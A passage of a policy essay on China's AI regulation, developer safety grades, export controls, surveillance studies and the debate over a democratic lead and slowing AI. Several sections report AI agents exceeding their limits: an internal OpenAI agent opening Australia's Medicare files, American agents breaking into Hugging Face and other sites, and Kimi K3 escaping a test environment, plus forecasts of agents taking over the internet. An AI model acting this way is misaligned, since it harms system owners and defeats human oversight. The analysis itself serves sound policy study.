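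China's measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that developers whose models could influence public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment before release. They must use lawful training data, and their models' output must fit "core socialist values". A national technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, from undermining state power to copyright infringement. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The company does much of the testing and sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose officials can also question the model themselves. The main aim is political control, though the tests also cover privacy and discrimination.

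*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the measures apply to services for the public but not to a company's internal research and use. This is a serious gap. The OpenAI agent that opened Australia's Medicare files was an internal version, so a Chinese equivalent could have done the same without being assessed.

Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label, and the CAC supervises them. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of that year's AI rules, reports that the main Chinese AI platforms have introduced labels and published their methods. The labels help people recognize fakes and may also help censors trace rumours.

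The newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a human personality. The law firm Latham & Watkins says they were prompted by the dangers of emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Picozza's *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026) reports that the draft would have required companies to detect extreme distress and step in, remind users to take a break after two hours, and send a security assessment to provincial regulators at launch and again at 1 million registered users. These rules come closest to ordinary consumer safety, although their official aims also include national security, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion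 addiction?* notes that the draft didn't cover products for users abroad, so a company could have sold foreigners a service that was illegal in China.

None of these rules deals mainly with catastrophic risk, but official guidance does mention it. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, acknowledged that people could misuse models that anyone can download. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the framework's response unsatisfying because it proposed little more than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, a state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

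Official concern about AI grew in 2026. The newsletter's September headlines report that the regulator had warned about loss of control and AI's use in biology, and that a third version of the framework had appeared. ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA* (2026) describes a text on the regulator's WeChat account that lists cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and the manipulation of public opinion among AI's dangers. Even so, visitors to China's main AI conference that July concluded that the authorities still cared mostly about information security and content, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

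### How quickly the rules took effect

The table compares how long rules took to go from a published draft, or a bill's introduction, to taking effect.

| Rules | Draft or bill | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
| China: deepfakes | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| China: generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| China: content labels | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
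| China: human-like services | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |
| California: SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York: RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU: duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |

China is clearly faster, but autocracy is only part of the reason. Agencies wrote all five Chinese rules, while the Western ones went through legislatures. China's government has also been slow when it has tried to pass a full AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one in its legislative plan in 2023, and it still hadn't been enacted when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* appeared in October 2026. An elected legislature could get some of the same speed by delegating to a regulator. The CAC would still have an advantage because it needn't worry much about a court striking down its rules, as American judges briefly did with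 the limits on leaded petrol.

The CAC also compromises. Its 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final measures only require steps to improve accuracy. In 2026, it dropped some proposed duties that companies would have struggled to carry out at scale, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But it strengthened protections for children. The draft of the 2026 rules would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent, while the final version bans virtual partners and family members for minors outright. This compares well with California and New York, where governors weakened companies' duties and added little protection in return. But unlike parents in those states, Chinese parents could not have turned to a vote or a lawsuit if the CAC had sided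 with the companies.

China's fines are similar in size to California's. Since January 2026, a company can be fined up to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, for the worst breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million*. Regulators can also suspend a business, a much bigger threat to a large developer. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* cites research that describes enforcement as selective and driven by campaigns that follow state or party orders. In one campaign, the Shanghai regulator had platforms remove more than 820,000 items and 2,700 AI agents by June 2025. Mondaq's review found that local penalties mostly concerned content and missing registrations.

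### What Chinese developers do about safety

Chinese developers publish little about their safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by the time of release. The companies may have tested many of the others privately, and the 2023 measures require some testing. The article gives no equivalent figure for American companies, so the count is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries.

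The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares countries. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The "risk assessment" category covers tests for dangerous abilities, and "current harms" includes privacy, watermarks and performance on safety benchmarks.

| Developer | Country | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms |
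|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- |
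| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

The five US companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But Z.ai and Alibaba scored above xAI, and the lowest-scoring developer is from France, a democracy covered by the world's most demanding AI law. The type of government evidently doesn't determine how careful a company is.

The Chinese companies' grades match what Chinese law requires. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which regulators check, but all three Chinese companies failed on tests for dangerous abilities. None had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected regulation, and called it "complete passivity" to leave plans for highly advanced AI entirely to the government. Large American developers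 also had a legal reason to publish a framework, because SB 53 has required them to since January.

The index has weaknesses. It relies on what companies publish or report in a survey, so a company that tests carefully but privately will score badly. Only one of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, answered the survey. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and one of the index's 37 indicators gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The panel did include Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, so it wasn't purely Western.

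Older evidence about risk frameworks is similar. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the commitments it signed at an international summit in Seoul the year before, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. The exception was Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, which published a risk framework with Concordia AI and the results of its own tests.

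Other Chinese evaluators have closer ties to the government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the industry ministry, which also promotes the AI industry, as Japan's industry ministry promoted nuclear power before Fukushima. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports a new state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. State evaluators do sometimes criticize the industry. The think tank that played down loss of control also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

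Foreign evaluators have interests as well. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, judges Chinese models as a threat to American national security, not on their safety for the people who use them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models too, so its findings are easier to compare. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke out of the test environment in one of the institute's tests. Unlike the American agents that summer, it didn't try to break into anyone else's website.

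### Open release and the draft export controls

Chinese developers usually release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Researchers and small companies get a powerful tool cheaply, but so do criminals. The security company CrowdStrike has said hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries.

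Beijing has had good reasons to accept the open release of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open release wins goodwill and investors for companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. On 16 October 2026, however, the government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would forbid the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping a test environment or copying itself. Developers would need a licence to export a frontier model if it was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in a global top ten.

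The computing threshold is the same as California's, but it wouldn't yet apply to any developer. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest training runs for released Chinese models used about a fifth of that amount. Four models exceed two trillion parameters. Open releases would get an "automatic" licence. Colville expects the government to use the licensing mainly to monitor releases, though it could later use it to delay or block them.

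It's hard to tell how much the planned export curbs are about safety. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk places more emphasis on protecting Chinese intellectual property and state security as motives. An export ban would protect foreigners from a dangerous model but leave it available inside China, which would be odd if safety were the main aim.

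Developers changed their products before the rules were final. By the end of November, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker cyberattack abilities, and Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. The draft rules probably influenced them, but may not be the only reason. Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers can't download, and Anthropic had already restricted its most capable cyber model in the United States.

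### Surveillance in autocracies and democracies

The best-known evidence on AI and repression is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They asked whether facial recognition helps China's rulers stay in power and whether the rulers' demand for it helps the companies that make it. They combined news-based records of about 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts.

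Local police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether these purchases reduced later protests, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest for reasons unrelated to politics. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

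The companies that won contracts also benefited. They produced about 49% more software in the next two years, including products for private customers, and became more likely to export. The study found no sign that this held back companies without contracts. Azhar's argument that researchers explore less when some questions are forbidden may still be true of other fields, but in facial recognition, government spending on repression seems to have funded innovation.

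The protest data come from news reports, which miss protests that censors hide. Places that buy cameras may also hire more police, so the weather comparison could reflect a general crackdown rather than the cameras' effect. Companies that win police contracts may already have been growing quickly. The results cover only one technology and don't show that autocracies are more inventive overall.

Other countries build such systems too. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six, four of them in democracies. They traced each system through ten stages, from original idea to current use, and looked for features that help governments coerce people or avoid accountability.

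| System | Where | Use | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing | Combines medical, location, phone and other data to single out Uyghurs for detention |
| Sfera | Moscow, Russia | Metro payments by face | As of 2022, police had detained 141 people identified through it for protesting |
| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Choosing military targets | Misidentified about 10% of targets; some analysts spent 20 seconds on each check |
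| Flock Safety | United States | Reading licence plates | Used in over 6,000 cities; police often gave vague reasons for their searches |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Policing | Operators have wide discretion and no specific law governs them |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often; the city shut it down |

Sania and colleagues expected these features to differ greatly between types of government but found them in both. Scattered systems can be as hard to control as centralized ones. For example, Flock Safety's cameras belong to businesses and neighbourhood associations as well as police forces, and informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state limits on the data.

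The study shows that democracies can build tools for repression, but it can't show that they use them as harshly as autocracies do. The researchers looked only for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work. Two systems that both combine personal data can also do very different amounts of damage. Amsterdam's wrongly flagged welfare applications, while Xinjiang's led to mass detention. The sample is small, and it leaves out the most secret systems because the researchers chose ones with enough public documentation in English.

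SlimmeCheck's end supports the idea that democracies correct mistakes. It is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have dismantled. The city tested it with outside evaluators and published the results, and officials then cited evidence that it did worse than the existing process. Sania and colleagues found no published results from the Xinjiang pilot. But Flock Safety's network and the British vans are still expanding, so a free press and elections don't guarantee that anyone will stop a system that voters think catches criminals.

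### Why few Chinese incidents are public

No Chinese developer has disclosed anything like the break-ins by American AI agents in 2026. Chinese agents may behave better, but reporting bias could easily explain the lack of disclosures too. China requires companies to report incidents quickly, but to officials rather than the public. According to Mondaq's review, most network operators must report a significant cybersecurity incident to the provincial regulator within four hours. Under separate guidance, AI companies should immediately report serious failures, including large data leaks and grave violations of core socialist values.

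California's incident reports also go to officials. But when Hugging Face caught intruders on its systems, it could tell the public, and Australian reporters and senators could ask for documents about Medicare. A Chinese newspaper that learned of a similar breach at a government agency would have to consider whether it could print the story. People learned of Kimi K3's escape through a foreign government's test, much as the world first learned of Chernobyl from a Swedish power station.

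Chinese developers may also really have fewer incidents. They have less computing power, so they may run fewer agents in training, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after searching billions of records. We can't tell from the number of public reports which explanation is right.

### Whether central control makes AI safer

The best argument for central control is that a government can act on a danger before companies organize against it. Chinese developers can't spend tens of millions to defeat a legislator who wrote a safety law. China already required assessments before release while Californian legislators were still debating whether to forbid dangerous releases. When people began installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on their own computers, a warning about its risks spread more than 100,000 times on WeChat. China's cyber emergency centre has since issued separate advice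 for users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, according to AI Safety in China. If Chinese leaders decided that frontier AI was too dangerous, they could probably stop it faster than any democracy.

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* cites nuclear power as a precedent because, by most accounts, China regulates its civil reactors well. But the paper attributes this to competence, transparency and oversight. Some of that oversight comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and China's AI regulator has no equivalent outside body scrutinizing it.

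The argument against central control is that good results depend on leaders wanting the right thing and hearing when it goes wrong. So far, China's leaders have asked companies mainly for acceptable content. Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules rather than as research worth doing for its own sake, so companies are unlikely to look for dangers that officials haven't named. Some of its interviewees blamed American limits on chips for leaving too little computing power for tests, but Chinese companies have an interest in saying so. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, told GZERO Media that China may be dangerously overconfident that it can control the technology.

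Outsiders would normally correct that kind of confidence, but in China they have few ways to do so. A Chinese engineer who thinks her company's agents are unsafe can tell her managers or the CAC. If both ignore her, she has no opposition politician, independent court or free newspaper to turn to. American engineers who warned about reactor valves before Three Mile Island were also ignored, but an independent commission later published their warnings.

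Internal use is still the most important gap in regulation. The CAC could close it with one more set of rules, which could take effect within a year if the agency moves at its usual pace.

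## Whether the evidence applies to frontier AI and which policies it supports

Lessons from reactors, drugs and petrol apply to frontier AI only if AI resembles them in the ways that mattered. It may differ in four of those ways: private companies make most of the main decisions, harm crosses borders easily, a catastrophe might leave no second chance to learn, and AI could weaken the citizens and officials on whom accountability depends.

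### Private decisions and foreign victims

Governments ran the plants at Mayak and Windscale, but private companies decide which frontier models to train, how to test them and when to release them. Private companies were also in control in earlier cases. Grünenthal sold thalidomide, Ethyl sold leaded petrol and TEPCO ran Fukushima. In each case, the outcome depended heavily on whether anyone outside the company had independent evidence and the power to act on it. These three cases are therefore better guides to AI than the Cold War military plants.

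AI may be harder for outsiders to monitor than anything those companies sold. Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, explains why in Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. New chips and data centres take months or years to build, and neighbours can see the data centres going up, but algorithms can improve without any new buildings. If AI systems start improving the algorithms of their successors, a company could make ten years' progress in one year without outsiders understanding what was happening. It might also keep its best models for its own research instead of selling them. Davidson's estimate of about a 50% chance of such runaway progress within five years is a personal guess, but the American votes against data centres fit his point that people react to what they can see.

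Most of the evidence for democracy's benefits also concerns a country's own residents. Researchers counted infant deaths inside the countries whose elections they were studying, so their results can't show how well American voters will protect foreigners. Australia's parliament could at least question OpenAI's executives about the Medicare breach, partly because Australia is an important market, but smaller countries may not be able to do even that. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that other countries could have less influence over the rules for AI if the United States and China treat AI mainly as a race.

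A duty to give notice of AI incidents, like the one in the nuclear notification treaty that followed Chernobyl, could be a modest, partial remedy. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach shows why it would be useful.

### Learning from the first accident

In the historical cases, democracies did best at exposing failures and correcting them after the harm was done. That helps only if the first failure leaves people time to learn from it. Leaded petrol did enormous damage, but Americans could still remove the lead afterwards. Suppose instead that a technology has a 3% chance each year of causing an irreparable disaster. A government that takes two years to fix the fault runs a risk of 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. One that takes 50 years, roughly as long as the US government took to limit leaded petrol, runs a risk of 78%.

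Much therefore depends on whether small AI accidents come before large ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats the attack on Hugging Face as a small accident that warns of larger ones. It injured nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that a group of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and the timing could easily be wrong. If he is even roughly right, elected governments have already had their warning and need to act much faster than they did on lead.

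If the worst failures happen without smaller ones first, a free press can't help much. The best precedent would then be the expert review that kept thalidomide out of the United States and East Germany. For AI, such a review might have to happen before a company uses a model internally, since the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were mostly still being tested or trained.

### Leaders who need fewer people

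Accountability also depends on leaders needing other people's cooperation. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers first shared power and concludes that they did so mostly out of self-interest. They needed willing soldiers, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industrial economies needed educated workers, whose skills gave them bargaining power. If machines do the fighting and the work, both reasons to share power weaken. Von Knebel adds that AI could help autocrats process information and prevent coups, favour the leaders with the fewest scruples, and widen inequality, which makes further democratisation less likely. He considers mass automation of labour and rising inequality the greatest threats.

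In selectorate theory, this means a smaller winning coalition under the same constitution, so even an elected president would have less reason to pay for safety inspections.

All of these forecasts rest on competing theories of history. Von Knebel himself finds little evidence for one popular theory, that rulers concede democracy because they fear armed citizens. The point about information is also debatable. Chinese leaders misjudged the harvests of 1958–61 because local officials lied to them, and software that adds up false reports will also get the total wrong. Satellites and sensors could bypass the officials, but only for what they can detect.

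Davidson's main concern is that AI systems could be too obedient. A soldier can refuse an illegal order, and a civil servant can delay one or question whether it is lawful, but a developer could build AI systems that do none of these things. Suppose an illegal surveillance programme needs 50 officials, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a reporter. The chance that at least one will do so is about 64%. If AI systems that always obey replace 45 of the officials, the chance drops to about 10%. Developers could instead train the systems to refuse illegal orders, but someone would have to decide what counts as illegal. If the president or the company makes that decision alone, the systems' refusals would not constrain whoever made it. The history of captured regulators suggests that legislatures should set such rules themselves and let courts review them.

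Davidson also expects political crises to speed up. If events moved ten times as fast, a government that took a day to decide would fall as far behind as one that takes ten days now. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to respond by giving one leader more power. He would rather have governments use AI systems to draft agreements within a day and leave the final decision to people. But nobody has negotiated an arms treaty this way, and officials who had no time to check a draft wouldn't really be making the decision.

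### The case for a democratic lead

The main policy that its supporters draw from the claim about democracy is the democratic lead, the aim that developers in democracies stay ahead of those in autocracies. Anthropic's *2028* argues for it from roughly five premises:

1. The political system in which the most capable AI first appears will shape the rules for using it.
2. Chinese leadership would be much worse than American leadership, because AI would let the Communist Party automate repression, help other autocrats to do the same and gain a military advantage.
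3. The United States can keep a lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips and American models.
4. A large lead makes AI safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to skip precautions and governments become reluctant to impose them.
5. A large lead also makes it easier to get China to cooperate on safety.

Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese developers' access to American chips in foreign data centres, deter distillation (training one company's model on the outputs of another's), and promote exports of American AI. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, American developers would have about 11 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

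Anthropic would profit from all of this. Chinese developers sell cheaper alternatives to its products, and export promotion would bring it customers. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Palantir and Scale AI also cited rivalry with China when they pushed for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

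Amodei has answered a related charge, that Anthropic wants regulation to keep competitors out. As Fortune (2026) reported in August, he said the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and help smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue. That is a fair answer for small competitors but not for large Chinese ones. A commercial motive is a good reason to check each premise of the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

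### What the answer turns on

Whether racing to keep a democracy in the lead reduces the expected loss from frontier AI depends mostly on how much racing improves the democracy's chances, how much risk it adds, and how much worse it would be for an autocracy to lead. Suppose, in an invented example with arbitrary units, that the expected loss is 10 if a democracy leads and 15 if an autocracy does. Without a race, each is equally likely to lead, so the expected loss is 12.5. Racing raises the democracy's chance of leading to 80%, but it adds 7 to the loss whoever leads, because everyone takes less care. The expected loss then rises to 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 22, or 18. But if the loss under an autocracy without a race is 40, because it includes tyranny as well as accidents, racing reduces the expected loss from 25 to 23.

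In general, racing is worthwhile when

increase in the democracy's chance of leading × extra loss if an autocracy leads > risk added by racing

With these numbers, the extra loss has to exceed 7 ÷ 0.3, or about 23. The table adds two variations.

| Loss if an autocracy leads | Risk added | Democracy's chance of leading after the change | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
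| 15 | 7 | 80% | 12.5 | 18 |
| 40 | 7 | 80% | 25 | 23 |
| 40 | 7 | 60%, because the autocracy races too | 25 | 29 |
| 15 | 0 | 80% | 12.5 | 11 |

The last row is closest to what Anthropic wants. Anthropic aims to slow China down, which doesn't require American developers to speed up. If chip controls add no risk, a lead is worth having even if autocratic leadership is only slightly worse than democratic leadership. If the lead also gives developers time for safety work, the controls could reduce risk. But American companies also compete with one another, so they may not use the time that way.

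The evidence on accidents can't justify a figure as high as 40. None of the studies of technological disasters shows that elections make them rarer, so the safety gap of 5 in the example may be too large. The case for a high figure depends on repression and war. China's surveillance of Xinjiang shows how its government uses AI for repression, but it built that system without leading the world in AI. The formula should therefore include only the extra harm China could do by being first instead of a few months behind.

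Anthropic's best evidence for such harm is its Mythos Preview model, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave selected partners early access, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had reached that level first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used the same ability to break into American infrastructure. A short lead in cyberattack abilities is therefore plausibly valuable, but this example doesn't show how valuable other kinds of lead are.

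The leading country may also stop being a democracy, a real concern given how far America's democracy scores fell in 2025. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the country becomes an autocracy after taking the lead and then causes the same loss of 40. The expected loss is 28 without racing and 27.8 with it, so the advantage of racing almost disappears. A policy of keeping a democracy in the lead should therefore include protecting American courts and elections.

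### Objections to the lead

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he complains that Amodei never says what it means to lead. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other runs AI in more factories and hospitals. Military strength also depends on minerals, energy, supply chains and trained engineers. He thinks an advantage matters if it lasts and lets one side do something the other can't detect or counter. This would be a better test than a ranking of models, and Mythos Preview might pass it for a while.

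Whether any lead can last is disputed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its controls on chips. It also notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Anthropic replies that Chinese developers kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, so the smuggling is probably substantial. The narrow gap could mean that the controls are poorly enforced, or that they don't work even when enforced. To find out which, the United States would have to enforce them properly and see whether the gap widens.

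Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance, and Anthropic concedes that the competition has no finish line. Anthropic's case therefore depends on the lead lasting long enough to change the rules for AI.

Bauschard's most worrying objection is that a large lead could start a war. In a 2025 report he cites, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might attack Taiwan or American interests before the advantage became permanent. On this view, even chip controls add risk, and the zero in the table's last row is too optimistic. Any estimate of how much risk they add is a guess, but Anthropic's argument that a big lead encourages China to cooperate omits the possibility that it could discourage cooperation.

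He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but then treats it as an obedient weapon in China's hands. Amodei does mention both dangers, saying that Chinese projects will run risks of losing control that American companies are "carefully preventing". His claim about American companies is hard to accept after the summer of 2026, when the break-ins that came to light were by American AI agents, though Chinese developers may have hidden theirs. An AI system that nobody controls would probably do similar damage wherever it was built, so the larger the share of the danger that comes from losing control, the less it matters which country leads.

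In *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026), *Noema* editor Nathan Gardels argues that democracies are at a disadvantage in governing AI because no institution in an open society has the authority to impose control. Legislators are slow, he says, the public is confused, and people suspect that executives who ask for regulation want a cartel. China's Communist Party, he argues, can give orders and won't tolerate a machine that threatens its rule.

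The speed of China's AI rules supports Gardels. But he also observes that, for the Communist Party, aligning AI with human values means aligning it with the Party. A government that can stop anything will use that power against what it fears, which in China has so far mostly been content it considers unacceptable. Gardels shows that an autocracy could control AI more firmly, but not that its people or anyone else would be safer. He also underestimates what elected governments can do once they have created a regulator. The EU can now withdraw a model from its market, and American drug regulators have stopped unsafe medicines for decades.

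### Slowing down together

Amodei's essay proposes "pacing", which means developing AI slowly enough for companies to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm that it is. The aim is to keep democracies' lead while reducing the danger of racing. First, each developer would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with autocracies, as far as they can verify compliance.

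According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, or China will overtake them. Amodei also writes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is really two or three months, developers can't take even one extra year under this plan unless the lead becomes much longer or China agrees. This explains why he wants both chip controls and Chinese cooperation. It also explains why China is suspicious. In The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), the analyst Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's computing power.

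Support for preparing to slow AI development is broad inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Altman agreed with Amodei in September, but the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not. Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", and China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think China's position could change if its own companies start to see serious dangers in their models.

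Leicht and Singer also explain what remains to be settled. Companies would have to agree on what to limit, such as models' abilities, computing power, or the share of computing power used to develop new systems. Someone would have to check compliance, and methods for doing so are at an early stage. The government would then have to impose the limits on any company that refused to join, because a single holdout could bring back almost all of the risk.

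American antitrust law may also stand in the way, because it restricts agreements between competitors and a joint decision to slow down could look like a cartel cutting its output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the threat of antitrust liability may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. A coordinated pause is the sharpest form of the problem, according to an article in Lawfare. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements that a regulator approves and publishes, which would also raise less suspicion of a cartel than private deals would.

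Whether rivals can agree depends on what each expects to gain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company does best by racing, whatever the others do. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, disagree in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts the others will do their part.

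Suppose two countries each gain 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race, and a country that slows down alone gains nothing. If racing alone brings only 6, each country does best by slowing down as long as it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Reliable inspections could then be enough to make an agreement hold. If racing alone brings 12, each country will race even when it knows the other has slowed down, so an agreement needs a penalty of more than 2 for cheating. Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he thinks the gain from racing alone is very large. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government's willingness to slow down therefore depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is, and evidence about accidents may change that willingness more than appeals for trust.

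Of the proposals in Amodei's plan, placing outside evaluators inside AI companies has the strongest historical support. Engineers gave warnings before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and an outsider working inside the company could have found them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators.

Karpf doubts that this will work without a law. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but those supervisors are there because governments require them. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the staff she works beside will eventually apply to join them. If the company or its investors pay her as much as the staff, she depends on the people she is checking. Ethyl's funding of lead research and TEPCO's hold over its regulator suggest that Karpf is right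 to worry. But he is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei also asks governments to make other companies accept evaluators. A law could settle most of this dispute by having the state choose and pay the evaluators and giving them the right to publish what they find.

### Giving the public a say

Evaluators who are chosen by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government either. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly as a witness that every side can believe. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both developers and national governments.

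Like Europe's climate assemblies, such a body might favour stricter rules than governments do, but it would face harder problems. If the organisers chose 1,000 people in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. The US government might not accept the assembly's verdict, and Chinese members might not be able to speak freely at home. The assembly would also depend on experts to tell it what was happening inside the companies. It could advise on how much risk is acceptable, but it couldn't replace inspections, and no government would have to obey it.

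*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents the Democracy Levels framework for companies and regulators, which centers on who has to obey whom. The framework ranks decisions by how much power an organization has handed to a democratic process, such as a vote or a citizens' assembly. The table applies it to rules on how far a chatbot may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Rules on persuasion |
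|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
| 1 | Informs | The public recommends, and the company interprets |
| 2 | Specifies | The public writes rules that apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a set procedure |
| 3 | Binds | The company can't veto the rules |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition is met |
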